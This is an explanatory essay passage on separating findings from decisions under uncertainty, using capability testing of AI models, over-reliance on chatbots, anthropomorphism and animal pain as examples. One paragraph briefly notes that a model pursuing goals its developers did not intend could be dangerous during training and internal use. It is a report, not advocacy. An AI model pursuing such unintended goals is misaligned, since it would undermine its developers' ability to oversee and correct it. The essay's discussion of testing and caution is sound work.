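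Suppose a company estimates, before testing, that a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability, and the company's threshold for action is 5%. Models without the ability always fail the test, and models with it fail 40% of the time because the test harness is poor. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is about 9%, so the company should act. If better elicitation reduces that 40% to 10%, a failure lowers the chance to about 2.4%, and the company can reasonably hold off.

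A company can test for misuse just before it releases a model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that waiting until then may be too late for a powerful model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, because training it and using it inside the company could already be dangerous.

Precautions against cyberattacks have drawbacks too. The skills needed to break into a network also help security teams find and repair its weaknesses, so withholding a model from everyone would leave defenders without a useful tool. Giving access only to vetted security teams is a partial precaution, like the cheaper safeguard in the earlier example.

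### When over-attribution costs more

People who rely on a model's work usually have more to lose from overestimating it. Suppose a shopkeeper uses an AI model to prepare her tax return. An accountant would charge £200 to check it and would catch any errors, while an unchecked error would cost £1,000. Wrongly trusting the model would cost her £800 more than paying the accountant, while an unnecessary check would waste £200. She should skip the check only if the return has at least an 80% chance of being right. She needs the model to get this return right, not just to be capable of doing tax returns.

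*Anthropomorphism*, the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human, may make people too trusting. One explanation, from the psychologist Justin Barrett, is that our ancestors lost little by mistaking a moving bush for a predator but could die by mistaking a predator for a moving bush. If he is right, people have inherited a bias that helped their ancestors survive but is less useful for deciding whether to rely on a chatbot.

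Barrett's explanation appears in a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, which lists 21 concerns about treating AI systems as human-like. They range from misplaced trust and emotional dependence to confusion over who is responsible when a system causes harm. The list doesn't measure how common or serious these problems are, but some of the research the review covers suggests what can go wrong.

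Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants worked on problems designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer, and could consult an AI assistant. Accurate advice improved their scores, but faulty advice made them do worse than people with no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave didn't test whether human-like features caused these effects, so the experiments are better evidence of over-reliance than of harm from anthropomorphism.

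Believing that a system is intelligent seems to matter more for trust than believing it has feelings. In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more emotion were slightly less likely to. The study doesn't show that these beliefs caused the difference, but it suggests that telling users a chatbot has no feelings may do little to stop them from trusting its answers too much.

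Crediting a system with feelings can cause other problems. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that one in five US adults in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient. Freire and colleagues also describe a study that examined 582 posts about mental health by users of Replika, a companion chatbot, and found patterns of emotional dependence. People who post about their mental health may not be typical users, so we can't tell from the study how common such dependence is.

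If an AI system did have feelings, wrongly denying them could also do harm. Decisions about its welfare therefore require estimates of how likely it is to have feelings and how much harm each error would do, separate from the estimates used to decide whether to trust its work.

### Reporting the finding and the decision separately

A report should state what the evidence supports before recommending any action. Alongside the decision, it should list the harm each possible error could cause and name whoever judged how serious that harm would be.

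| Question | Finding | Costlier error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May cooks boil live lobsters? | Lobsters may feel pain, but nobody has proved it | Denying pain that they feel | Require stunning first where it is available |
| Should a company release a model? | Testers have not seen it break into a defended network, but cannot rule it out | Denying a dangerous ability | Restrict access and keep testing |
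| Should the shopkeeper file the return unchecked? | The model gets about 70% of such returns right | Trusting a return that is wrong | Pay the accountant |

When questions of fact and policy are mixed, each side can suspect the other of choosing its facts to suit its policy. Critics have called research on pain in fish and crustaceans "mission oriented", and Elwood says a key aim of these critics is to prevent changes to fishing. The critics also have reason to want the questions kept separate. Faunalytics' *Aquatic Animal Welfare* summarises a paper that advises scientists to keep questions about sentience and pain apart from their ethical implications.

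Keeping the finding separate from the decision about treatment also makes a report easier to update. If stunning equipment becomes cheaper, a government can require it without waiting for new experiments. When Barr and Elwood undermined the morphine evidence, everyone had reason to revise the finding, whatever they thought about how crabs should be treated.

The separation can't be complete, because scientists also make choices about errors. The usual 5% cut-off for a significant result, for example, is a decision about how often to risk a false alarm. Researchers should therefore report how strong their evidence is, not just whether it passed their threshold, so that readers for whom errors have different consequences can apply a different threshold.
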